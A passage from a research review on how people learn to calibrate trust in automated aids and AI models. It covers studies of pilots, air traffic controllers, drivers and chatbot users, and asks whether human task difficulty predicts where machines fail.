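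The shorter distance could reflect better judgement or greater caution. The weather got worse on every flight, so a pilot who had become more willing to turn back in any conditions would have done well. When Kim measured how close pilots came to the turning point that three experts had chosen, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The result for cloud height is open to the same doubt. Thirty-two of the 40 pilots overestimated the height of the cloud base, and Kim averaged errors in both directions, so pilots who just guessed lower would have appeared more accurate. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *The Impact of a Weather Training Tool (WeatherWise) on Pilot Decision-Making*, Kim, Wiegmann and Shappell (2012) describe the trained pilots as more accurate and more conservative. Including flights on which threatening weather cleared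 up would help distinguish better judgement from greater caution, because only pilots with better judgement would turn back on the right flights and continue on the others.

Pilots who make better use of cues aren't always more cautious. In *Cue-utilisation typologies and pilots' pre-flight and in-flight weather decision-making*, Wiggins, Azar and colleagues selected 20 pilots based on their performance on a set of cue-based aviation tasks and had them fly a simulator into worsening weather. The pilots who made greater use of cues were more likely to continue as planned, while the others more often descended or diverted. The skilled pilots may have judged correctly that they could go on, or their skill may have made them overconfident. Because the study compared pilots who already differed, it can't show what training would do, but it suggests that an early diversion isn't always evidence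 of good cue use.

### Feedback about a decision aid

Weather training teaches people about the environment, but someone observing a machine also needs to know how the machine responds to that environment. Seong and Bisantz (2008) provided this kind of information in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*. Participants identified aircraft with the help of automated aids of varying quality, and some also received lens-model feedback about the aid.

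*Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) explains that lens-model feedback, which usually describes people's own past judgements, can also show them in advance how another judge, human or automated, uses the available information and how well it performs. For instance, an operator who learns that an aid gives heavy weight to an unreliable sensor can discount the aid's answers when they are based mainly on that sensor.

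Participants who received the information performed significantly better than those who didn't, and they could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also corresponded more closely to the aid's quality. Of these experiments, this one most resembles working with an automated teammate. Its result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate a change in cue weights, because the feedback gave participants new facts about the aid. They might have improved without changing how they weighed the cues they could already see. The finding on trust is about differences between good and bad aids, and it doesn't show whether participants knew which of a good aid's answers to doubt.

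## Whether task difficulty predicts when a machine will fail

Training can raise the weight people give a useless cue as easily as a useful one, so emphasis helps only if the third premise also holds, that the cue is valid for the machine in question. A machine's failures depend on how hard a task is for the machine. Task difficulty seems an obvious cue to emphasise because people know from experience that hard tasks cause mistakes, but that experience is of tasks that are hard for humans.

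### Four kinds of case

A task can be easy or hard for the person and easy or hard for the machine, which gives four combinations. Difficulty differs between person and machine in the two earlier examples, the crowded sector and the period before the announced turn, and matches in the other two cases in this table.

| | Easy for the software | Hard for the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for the controller** | Two aircraft cruising steadily on crossing routes | An aircraft about to make a turn that its pilot has just announced |
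| **Hard for the controller** | A crowded sector where every aircraft follows its flight plan | Several aircraft dodging a storm in shifting wind |

A controller who expects the software to fail at the tasks she finds hard will be right to trust it with the cruising aircraft and to doubt it near the storm. But she will also doubt it needlessly in the crowded sector and trust it too much before the announced turn.

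*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that strong language models had trouble with garden-path sentences, whose opening words mislead readers about the structure. People also find these sentences hard. But the same models outperformed people on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses.

Suppose the aid in the earlier example is right on 88% of cases, whether they look hard or easy. An observer who overrides it on the 20% that look hard will get 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 75% = 85.4% of cases right, no better than if she had overridden it on a random 20%.

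People also differ in which cases they find hard. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) compared people's confidence with an AI's on ten images. People classified three of the images equally accurately but differed greatly in their confidence. The AI had low confidence on two of those three, while people had medium to high confidence. A trainer who tells people to watch for hard cases therefore has to say whether that means cases most people get wrong or cases they find hard themselves.

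### School mathematics and ChatGPT

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found that how difficult a maths problem was for humans barely predicted whether ChatGPT 3.5 would get it wrong. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, based on about 41 answers per problem. Difficulty ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

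ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, and it failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. A problem's difficulty for people explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success, a correlation of about −0.04. With 414 problems, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.14, but difficulty would still be a poor guide to when ChatGPT will fail.

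People still relied on difficulty to predict whether ChatGPT would succeed. In one experiment, 911 participants each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, with a small payment for accuracy. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply.

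Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but they overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones. They had just attempted each problem themselves, which may have made its difficulty more prominent than it would be to someone who only watches.

Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection and describe it with a formula:

perceived machine difficulty = λ·δ_H + (1 − λ)·δ_A

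Here δ_H is human difficulty, δ_A is machine difficulty and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They derive λ by assuming that people start from human difficulty and adjust it using whatever they know about the machine:

λ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_H²)

In this equation, σ_s is the amount of noise in people's information about the machine, and σ_H is how much they expect machine difficulty to differ from human difficulty. Projection is a sensible guess for someone who knows little about a machine. According to the formula, a trainer could reduce projection by giving people better information about where the machine fails (a smaller σ_s) or by convincing them that different things are hard for machines and people (a larger σ_H).

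Projection also affects what people learn from a single result. If a student fails a problem that almost everyone can solve, a teacher has good reason to doubt her general ability, and success on a very hard problem is good evidence of high ability. Participants applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT. When they saw it succeed, their estimate for another problem rose by an extra 0.16 percentage points for each point of difficulty of the solved problem. When they saw it fail, their estimate fell by 0.08 percentage points less for each point of difficulty of the failed problem.

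### Using the machine for everything

Someone who judges a machine by a single general ability will tend to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by having people choose 60 times whether a person or an AI should do a mathematics problem. Half the problems came from a set people find easy and half from a set they find hard, and participants saw whether each choice succeeded. Participants then chose whether the person or the AI should do a final batch from each set.

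| Who does the problems | Easy set | Hard set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does both sets | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| The AI does both sets | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| A person does the easy set and the AI the hard set | 78% | 66% | 72% |

How hard people found a problem didn't predict whether this AI would fail on it, but it did predict whether a person would, so it was still useful for dividing the work. The best plan was to override the AI on problems that people find easy, whereas a general warning about hard tasks would suggest overriding it on the hard ones.

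The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. One group of 59 people saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. Another group of 58 saw the same AI as a black box, with no human references. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both sets, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

The fall in overuse is better established than the improvement in people's choices. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also made people less likely to choose the AI for everything, but it didn't make them more likely to choose the best plan. Many of them had misjudged which set of problems was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux then labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the smaller sample, and the improvement appeared. Both groups in that sample saw the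 labels, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the labels helped. The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but its effect on overuse remained when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations.

### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to a library of answers that people had checked, so its typical mistake was to give a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

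The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from the chatbot Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were understandable mistakes for 451 participants and strange mistakes for the other 454. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy dropped 80% more after the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Within three weeks, only about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-mistake group and 15 (3.3%) in the other group had used Dewey, so the evidence on actual use is thin.

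Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had reported a similar result for simpler automation in a 2006 paper whose title states the finding, *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*. A newer Microsoft Research experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker reaction to such failures. Each of 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

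More errors reduced the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid about a cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). But errors on easy diagrams did more to lower participants' general expectations of how well AI would perform for them.

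These results conflict less than they appear to. Based on the slope of 0.08 in the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, five percentage points are worth about 2.5 cents, and the Microsoft data can't rule out a difference that small. People may react to errors on easy tasks in both settings, but too weakly for the effect to be detectable in bids.

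The average bid could also hide the learning that matters most for resolution. Suppose people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Their average would barely change, even though they had learned where the tool was weak. Anthis and colleagues made the pattern easy to notice by showing the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, and suggest people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors as long as it is clear.

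### Predicting people and predicting machines

Difficulty is one of several things people use to generalise from a machine's past answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, and they were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

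The researchers give an example of how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is better by any ordinary test, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may reasonably assume that it can do all easier mathematics, and will then give it problems that it gets wrong. The user of the first model gives it only arithmetic, which it always gets right.

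Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict people's estimates and compared those predictions with the actual answers of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes did little harm, and worst when they were so harmful that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. The scores in the high-harm case were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are now old. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) adds that participants generalised well about other people and much worse about language models, and that more experience with the models might narrow the gap.

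In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap using a moon-landing video game. After 30 practice rounds, 119 students watched between half and three-quarters of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. A person had flown some of the landings and an AI trained by trial and error had flown the others, and both succeeded equally often. The person usually steadied the ship above the pad and came down, while the AI tended to drift outside the pad and slide back along the ground.

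Students who knew whether a person or an AI was flying correctly predicted 70% of the person's successes and 66% of the person's failures, but only 62% and 54% of the AI's. This gives a d′ of about 0.9 for the person and 0.4 for the AI. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, always guessing "success" would have been more accurate than the students' predictions about the AI. The gap was similar when students didn't know who was flying, so it probably came from the AI's unfamiliar way of flying. The students believed they had predicted both pilots equally well.

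Students who were better at landing the ship were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident in their predictions. This weakens the case for teaching people to judge a machine by making them better at its task. However, the students hadn't had much chance to become skilled, as they landed only about 10% of their own attempts.

### Newer models

How difficult people find a task predicts the performance of many recent language models better than it predicted ChatGPT 3.5's performance on school mathematics. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine models, including GPT-5, on 19 combinations of task and language. The models tended to do well on the tasks that people did well on, with an average correlation of 0.52 (0.47 for GPT-5). These correlations are across whole tasks, though, and an observer usually has to judge individual cases.

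van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide evidence on individual cases from a much newer model. Each of their 200 Dutch puzzles gives three clues to different meanings of one word, and three people attempted each puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, solved 88.8% of them at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 59.2%.

| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
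|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

The 43 puzzles that no person solved make up about a fifth of the test but account for about half of Sol's errors. If an observer ranked Sol's answers by how many people had solved each puzzle, a right answer would rank above a wrong one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for GPT-4.1 is about 70%, so human difficulty is about equally useful as a cue for both models, even though Sol performs far better. An observer who knew only how hard she found each puzzle would do somewhat worse.

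Sol's accuracy was 23 points lower on the puzzles nobody solved than on those everyone solved. People wrongly expected a similar drop, of 25 points, from ChatGPT 3.5 in mathematics, so an expectation that is badly wrong for one machine could be roughly right for another.

Difficulty can also be a valid cue on some topics and useless on others. In the French trivia test of *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones. On their weakest topics, the models were close to guessing at every level, while people's scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. Trusting a model with an easy question on such a topic is therefore about as risky as trusting it with a hard one.

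Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found that language models had more trouble than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers were numbers or had no Wikipedia entry. These features may be better cues than difficulty, because a user can notice that an answer is a number without estimating how hard the question is for a machine.

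In some work, how hard people find a task still doesn't detectably predict whether a machine will fail at it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies in which language models marked pupils' short answers. The questions on which human markers disagreed most weren't reliably the ones that models marked worst. Markers can disagree because the marking scheme is vague, while a model may make mistakes because of children's spelling, so there is little reason to expect both problems on the same questions.

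### When emphasising difficulty helps

A valid cue to the machine's errors isn't always a reason to override it. On the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, Sol was less accurate than usual but still right 72.5% of the time. Another person would probably solve a few of them, but replacing Sol's answers with that person's would lose far more correct answers than it gained. For someone who could look up the answers, however, those puzzles would be a good place to start, because Sol is wrong on them more often.

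The worked example below shows how these two responses differ. In every row, the aid is right on 88% of all cases, a fifth of cases look hard, and the observer is right 75% of the time on her own. The last column assumes she can check an answer and correct any mistake she finds.

| Aid's accuracy on cases that look hard | Aid's accuracy on the rest | She overrides on cases that look hard | She checks cases that look hard |
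|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 91% | 96% |
| 75% | 91.25% | 88% | 93% |
| 88% | 88% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| 98% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 88.4% |

Telling her to override the aid on hard cases helps only if the aid's accuracy on them is below her own 75%, and does harm if the aid is more accurate than she is. Telling her to check the aid's answers on hard cases improves on the 90.4% accuracy that checking a random fifth of its answers would give, provided the aid is less accurate on hard cases than its 88% average. If its accuracy on hard cases is between 75% and 88%, she should therefore check those answers when she can and accept them when she can't.

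The mathematics experiment suggests that people may already give difficulty too much weight. For a machine like ChatGPT 3.5, a trainer might help people more by telling them to ignore difficulty than by emphasising it. To choose between these instructions, the trainer needs a record of how often the machine and its users fail on the same cases. The trainer may also find better cues than difficulty in that record.

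People can learn where a machine is weaker than they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions were harder for the people, some were harder for the AIs, and some were hard for both. Teams could mute an AI to stop it answering on its own, and they did so up to 30% more on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning. They let the AIs answer on literature and military history, where the AIs did well.

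The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs at times than they would have by leaving them on throughout. The conditions helped the teams, because the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI and each game had a theme. In ordinary work, topic is probably a less reliable cue to when an AI will fail.

In another part of the game, teams saw answers and explanations from two AIs before choosing a final answer. In one round, one AI gave the same answer as the players and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer and reported 80%. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited text from the question that they could check. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations, and only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correct answers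 and the answers teams chose. They didn't vary the explanations experimentally, so AIs that cited evidence may simply have been better at the questions.

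## Telling people in which situations the automation is less reliable

Once a trainer knows where a machine is weak, the simplest form of emphasis is to tell people about the weakness before they start work, which researchers call situation-specific training. In the two aviation experiments that tested it, the researchers had built the weakness into the software, so the cue was valid. They could therefore test whether people who know about a weakness trust the machine more selectively and get better results.

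### Controllers and a conflict detector

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (2003), Masalonis had air traffic controllers look for conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation, with help from an automated detector. The detector was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis told only one of the two groups of controllers that the detector would do worse in those scenarios.

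The trained controllers trusted the detector less in Free Flight scenarios, as intended, but their overall performance was no better. They were more likely to report a conflict whether or not there was one.

An invented example shows why this is a response bias. Suppose untrained controllers report 84% of real conflicts and mistakenly report 16% of safe pairs as conflicts, while trained controllers report 93% and 31%. Given 100 conflicts and 100 safe pairs, the trained controllers catch nine more conflicts and raise 15 more false alarms. Both groups have a d′ of about 2.0, so they are about equally good at telling a conflict from a safe pair. Only c has changed, from 0 to about −0.5, which means the trained controllers are more inclined to report a conflict. If the training had improved discrimination, they would have caught the extra conflicts without raising so many false alarms.

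The shift may still be worth having, since a missed conflict is far worse than a false alarm. But a supervisor could probably produce it by asking controllers to report anything doubtful, without mentioning flight plans.

The trained controllers were also more likely to say that they accepted the detector's judgements without question, and accepting them was usually right. They may have felt free to rely on the detector in normal traffic because they knew when it was less reliable. However, Masalonis measured acceptance with a new questionnaire, so this is evidence only of what controllers said about their reliance.

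Controllers' trust was associated with their acceptance of the detector's judgements only in the untrained group. This fits poorly with the case for emphasis, which assumes that training changes trust and that trust then changes reliance. Lee and See supported their argument partly with training of this kind, but in this study the training changed trust without improving performance.

### Rerouting aircraft around storms

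Masalonis later worked on a second experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (2017), Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis tested 16 volunteers from one of the agency's research centres, all with no experience of managing traffic flow. In each scenario, a volunteer had four minutes to find new routes for five flights after a storm closed the planned route. Each flight had six other routes, each worth up to 1,000 points depending on the weather, congestion and delay. Calling up a route's details took three seconds. In most scenarios, a software tool recommended one or three routes and showed their details immediately.

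The tool's recommendations were good in some scenarios and mediocre in others. When it recommended a single route per flight in a reliable scenario, it picked the best of six routes for four of the five flights and the second best for the fifth. In an unreliable scenario, it always picked the second or third best. Participants also had to report crowded sectors and deal with messages. The researchers varied the workload by requiring either four or ten responses to each of these two tasks.

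All 16 participants knew that the quality of the recommendations would vary between scenarios. Eight of them saw three extra slides about when the quality would be high. The slides explained that the tool used one of two algorithms. Its developers had designed Algorithm X with United Airlines dispatchers, for eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver, and Algorithm Y with JetBlue dispatchers, for westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Each algorithm worked better for flights in the direction it was designed for. Participants in this group kept a reference card with this rule on it.

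Both groups could see the algorithm and the direction of flight before each scenario, but people without the slides had little chance of working out the rule. The automation was reliable in half the scenarios for each algorithm and half the scenarios for each direction, so neither cue had any validity on its own, and only the combination predicted reliability. A lens model that simply added up the cues would also fail to capture the rule.

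Woroch and colleagues described situations instead of giving a percentage because of an experiment that Wiegmann published in 2002. Some of his participants knew how reliable an aid was and tried to agree with it about as often as it was right. In a task with two possible answers, someone who agrees with an 80% accurate aid on a random 80% of cases will be right only 68% of the time.

The table compares the scores of the trained and untrained groups.

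| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | No difference (F(1,14) = 0.01, p = 0.94) |
| With the tool, all scenarios | Trained group higher, but not significantly (F(1,14) = 3.35, p = 0.09) |
| With the tool, low workload | No difference (t(14) = 0.39, p = 0.70) |
| With the tool, high workload | Trained group higher (t(14) = 2.99, p = 0.01) |
| Whether the effect of training depended on workload | Yes (F(1,14) = 13.29, p = 0.003) |

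Both groups averaged between 4,000 and 4,300 out of a possible 5,000 points at both workloads. The advantage from training was therefore less than 6% of the maximum score.

Woroch and colleagues attribute the effect of workload to how much time people had to check the tool's recommendations. Calling up all six routes for five flights takes 90 seconds of the four minutes, so people with little else to do could compare most of the routes themselves and hardly needed to know whether the tool was reliable. Busy people had to depend on it more, and those who knew when it was reliable could save their checking for the scenarios where it wasn't. The scores fit this explanation, since unreliable recommendations lowered them most when workload was high.

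The training also appears to have improved resolution. On a ten-point scale, trained participants rated the tool's performance 7.19 in reliable scenarios and 4.03 in unreliable ones, while untrained participants rated it 5.46 and 4.75. Trained participants also said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable, whereas untrained participants said they relied on it about equally in both kinds of scenario.

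In this study, warning people about the tool's weak points did not make them wary of everything it did. At the end, the trained group rated themselves more likely to use its suggestions than the untrained group did (6.56 against 4.81). Masalonis's controllers had also become more accepting in general.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone holding a card that identifies a scenario as unreliable has a reason to rate the tool low, whatever she has noticed about its recommendations. The researchers also found no sign that the effect of training on scores depended on whether the tool was reliable, so it is unclear whether trained people gained by accepting good recommendations faster or by rejecting mediocre ones.

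### What sixteen people can show

With eight people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for three slides. The difference under high workload was about that size, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.6 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be modest or enormous. The study found no difference under low workload, but that estimate is just as imprecise, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.2.

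The evidence that workload mattered is stronger, because each person worked under both conditions. The researchers' four-factor analysis could test 15 effects, and multiplying the workload effect's p-value by 15 gives 0.045, so it just survives a strict correction for multiple tests.

Six of the 16 volunteers worked in a laboratory that studies how people use such systems, and they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Woroch and colleagues also expect experienced traffic managers to behave differently, since they have their own solutions and may ignore a tool that disagrees with them. This is still the best evidence that telling people about specific weak points can improve results, and it applies to busy novices with a simple rule and a reminder card.

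### A general warning about an autonomous pilot

Trainers can warn people that a machine makes mistakes even if they can't say when it will fail. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), Johnson, Demir and colleagues tested such a warning on 30 three-person crews who flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. In each crew, two participants acted as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher following a script in another room.

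Every crew had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then five 40-minute missions. From the second mission onwards, the pilot sometimes made mistakes, for example misunderstanding messages or flying towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course. At other times the equipment failed, for example when the photographer's screen stopped showing flight data.

Ten crews received trust calibration training. Their slides described the pilot as still in development, prone to mistakes, and requiring persistence from the crew. During practice, the pilot replied slowly, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

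Another ten crews received coordination training without such a warning. In their practice mission, the pilot sent and requested important information after 20 seconds, instead of the usual 60, to set an example of good communication. The last ten crews, the control group, had ordinary training.

| Measure | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No better than control | Better than control (p = 0.02) |
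| Overcoming equipment failures | No better than control | No better than control |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Not significantly better than control (p = 0.17) | Better than control (p = 0.007) |
| Information offered for each request made | No higher than control | Higher than both other groups |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | Higher than both other groups | Not significantly different from control |

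The efficiency result is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis used hundreds of individual targets but only ten crews received each kind of training.

Johnson and colleagues meant the warning to lower people's initial expectations, so that the pilot's later failures wouldn't destroy their trust. The calibration group's trust held steady from the first mission to the last, but the researchers didn't compare it with the pilot's actual record, so it may not have matched the pilot's reliability. People who still trust the pilot after several failures may have expected them, or may have learned too little from them. Training also had no significant effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

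The warning had little chance of improving performance because it told people that the pilot made mistakes but not when, so it couldn't help them separate its good decisions from its bad ones. Johnson and colleagues add that nobody else could fly the drone, so the crew could only keep working with the pilot or give up. Crews with coordination training dealt better with the pilot's failures even though nobody had warned them about its faults, perhaps because they had learned to send it information promptly.

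### Teaching drivers about weak points or about responsibility

Driver-assistance systems have many more weak points than Woroch and colleagues' tool. Many cars now have adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which helps with steering. Both can fail for many reasons, such as faded lane markings or a vehicle that cuts in too close. Some researchers argue that drivers would do better to learn one general lesson, that they are always responsible for the car.

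DeGuzman compared the two approaches in her doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023). She argues that people can't be expected to learn and remember every limitation of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), that they forget the ones they never experience, and that software updates can change the list. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), the published version of her first comparison, states its conclusion in its title.

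For this comparison, she made two videos of about eight minutes each. The limitation-focused video went through 20 situations in which cruise control might not work and 21 in which lane-keeping might not. The responsibility-focused video covered only two situations and showed each twice. In one, a slower car cut in while the driver was looking at a phone, and the two cars collided. The video then repeated the scene with an attentive driver, who braked in time. The other situation was similar, with missing lane markings as the cause.

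In an online study, 62 drivers, half of whom had used both systems, watched one of these videos. Before the video, after it, and again at least four weeks later, they watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do in each if the systems were on. Half the clips showed a reason to take over.

DeGuzman found no difference between the videos in how well people distinguished clips that required a takeover from those that didn't. Drivers who had never used the systems improved after training and kept the improvement at the follow-up. Since everyone watched a video and saw the same clips each time, familiarity with the clips may explain part of the improvement.

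Both videos made people more inclined to take over in general, and the limitation-focused video had the stronger effect at first. Its viewers leaned towards taking over whether or not the clip showed a reason to, much as Masalonis's trained controllers leaned towards reporting conflicts. By the follow-up, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The limitation-focused group also trusted the systems less in clips where the systems should have worked. DeGuzman counts this as a drawback of the approach, but the difference is averaged over all three rounds of clips. One of those rounds came before anyone had seen a video, so the groups may have differed from the start.

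A long list of failures could also put people off using the systems. Among drivers who had never used them, 44% of those who watched the limitation-focused video became less interested in using them, compared with 13% in each of the other groups. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the interviews suggest a reason. One participant took the video as a list of when not to use the systems, and couldn't see the point of them if the driver still had to pay full attention.

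### The two approaches in a driving simulator

DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulator to measure their behaviour. Thirteen had watched a limitation-focused video, 13 a responsibility-focused one and 14 neither. All could do a distracting task on a screen beside them. An attention monitor showed a warning icon if they looked away from the road for three seconds, and beeped after four.

Each driver faced eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and the driver-assistance systems could handle only half of them. Both videos had covered the kind of event in which another vehicle changed lanes in front of the car, but not the kind in which the traffic ahead braked.

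Drivers with responsibility-focused training paid more attention to the road. In the period before each hazard became visible, they made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more at the distracting task than untrained drivers, and 65% fewer than those with limitation-focused training. When they took over, they did so sooner than either other group. DeGuzman found no benefit of limitation-focused training over no training.

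These drivers were more watchful, but they weren't detectably better at judging when the car needed help. They took over no more often than other drivers, and they reacted earlier by a similar amount whether or not the systems could have coped alone. They also came just as close to the vehicle in front, so reacting earlier didn't measurably increase their safety margin. Taking over unnecessarily has very little downside for a driver, so general watchfulness may be all the training needs to achieve.

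The specific content of the training still seemed to matter. The journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports additional benefits for the events that the training covered. When another vehicle was about to change lanes, drivers given responsibility-focused training had 4.7 times higher odds of preparing for it in advance than drivers given no training (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 13.8). They had no such advantage when the traffic ahead braked.

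The responsibility-focused video also taught people about specific weak points, which complicates the contrast between the two approaches. It covered far fewer of them, and it used moving scenes with consequences, while the other video used still pictures. DeGuzman acknowledges that the pictures may have held people's attention less well. Her results might therefore mean that a few memorable cases work better than a long list, which would support emphasising one or two cues.

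The approaches can also be combined. DeGuzman cites a 2023 simulator study by Zheng and colleagues, in which drivers who learned about both their responsibilities and the limitations of cruise control used and trusted it more than drivers who learned only about the limitations.

### Training for cars that ask the driver to take over

A newer experiment, reported in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (2026), combined both kinds of content from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked 48 newly licensed drivers to take over a simulated self-driving car when it approached roadworks or fog. One group learned only how to operate the car. A second also learned about the limits of automation, the effects of distraction, past crashes and the driver's legal liability. A third had these lessons and then practised taking over.

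Both groups that had the lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the first group, a useful gain when the car gives six or ten seconds' warning. Trust ratings didn't differ between the groups, so greater caution about the automation probably doesn't explain the faster reactions. Because the lessons covered limitations and responsibility together, the experiment can't show which helped. It also didn't test whether people can tell when a machine is likely to fail, since the car told them when to take over.

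### When knowing the weak points helps

The aviation and driving results may differ because the people had different decisions to make. Woroch and colleagues' participants had to divide a few minutes between checking the tool and doing other work, so knowing when it was reliable helped them decide where to save time. A driver using cruise control and lane-keeping has to watch the road in every situation, so she can't safely reduce her attention, however well she knows the systems' limits.

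A driver may first need to understand this role. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety warns in *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2026) that drivers may understand it poorly, and describes education as only one way to promote appropriate use.

A list of weak points can even encourage such a driver to relax. After watching DeGuzman's limitation-focused video, two people said they would feel more comfortable doing other things at the wheel in situations where the systems should work, which one of them compared to a green light. Their reliance had become more selective, as advocates of emphasis would hope, but they would be looking away from the road if the car failed in a situation the video hadn't covered.

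## Finding where an AI system fails and teaching those cases

Woroch and colleagues could warn people about their routing tool's weak points because they had designed those weak points into it. Models that learn from data come with no list of weak points, and how hard people find a task is often a poor guide to where a model will fail. A trainer who wants to emphasise a valid cue therefore first has to find out where the model goes wrong.

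### Error boundaries

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it is simple, if it separates errors cleanly from correct answers, and if each case has few features to consider. For example, a hospital model that errs only on older patients with high blood pressure has a simple boundary. If it also errs on younger patients with low blood pressure, doctors have more to learn.

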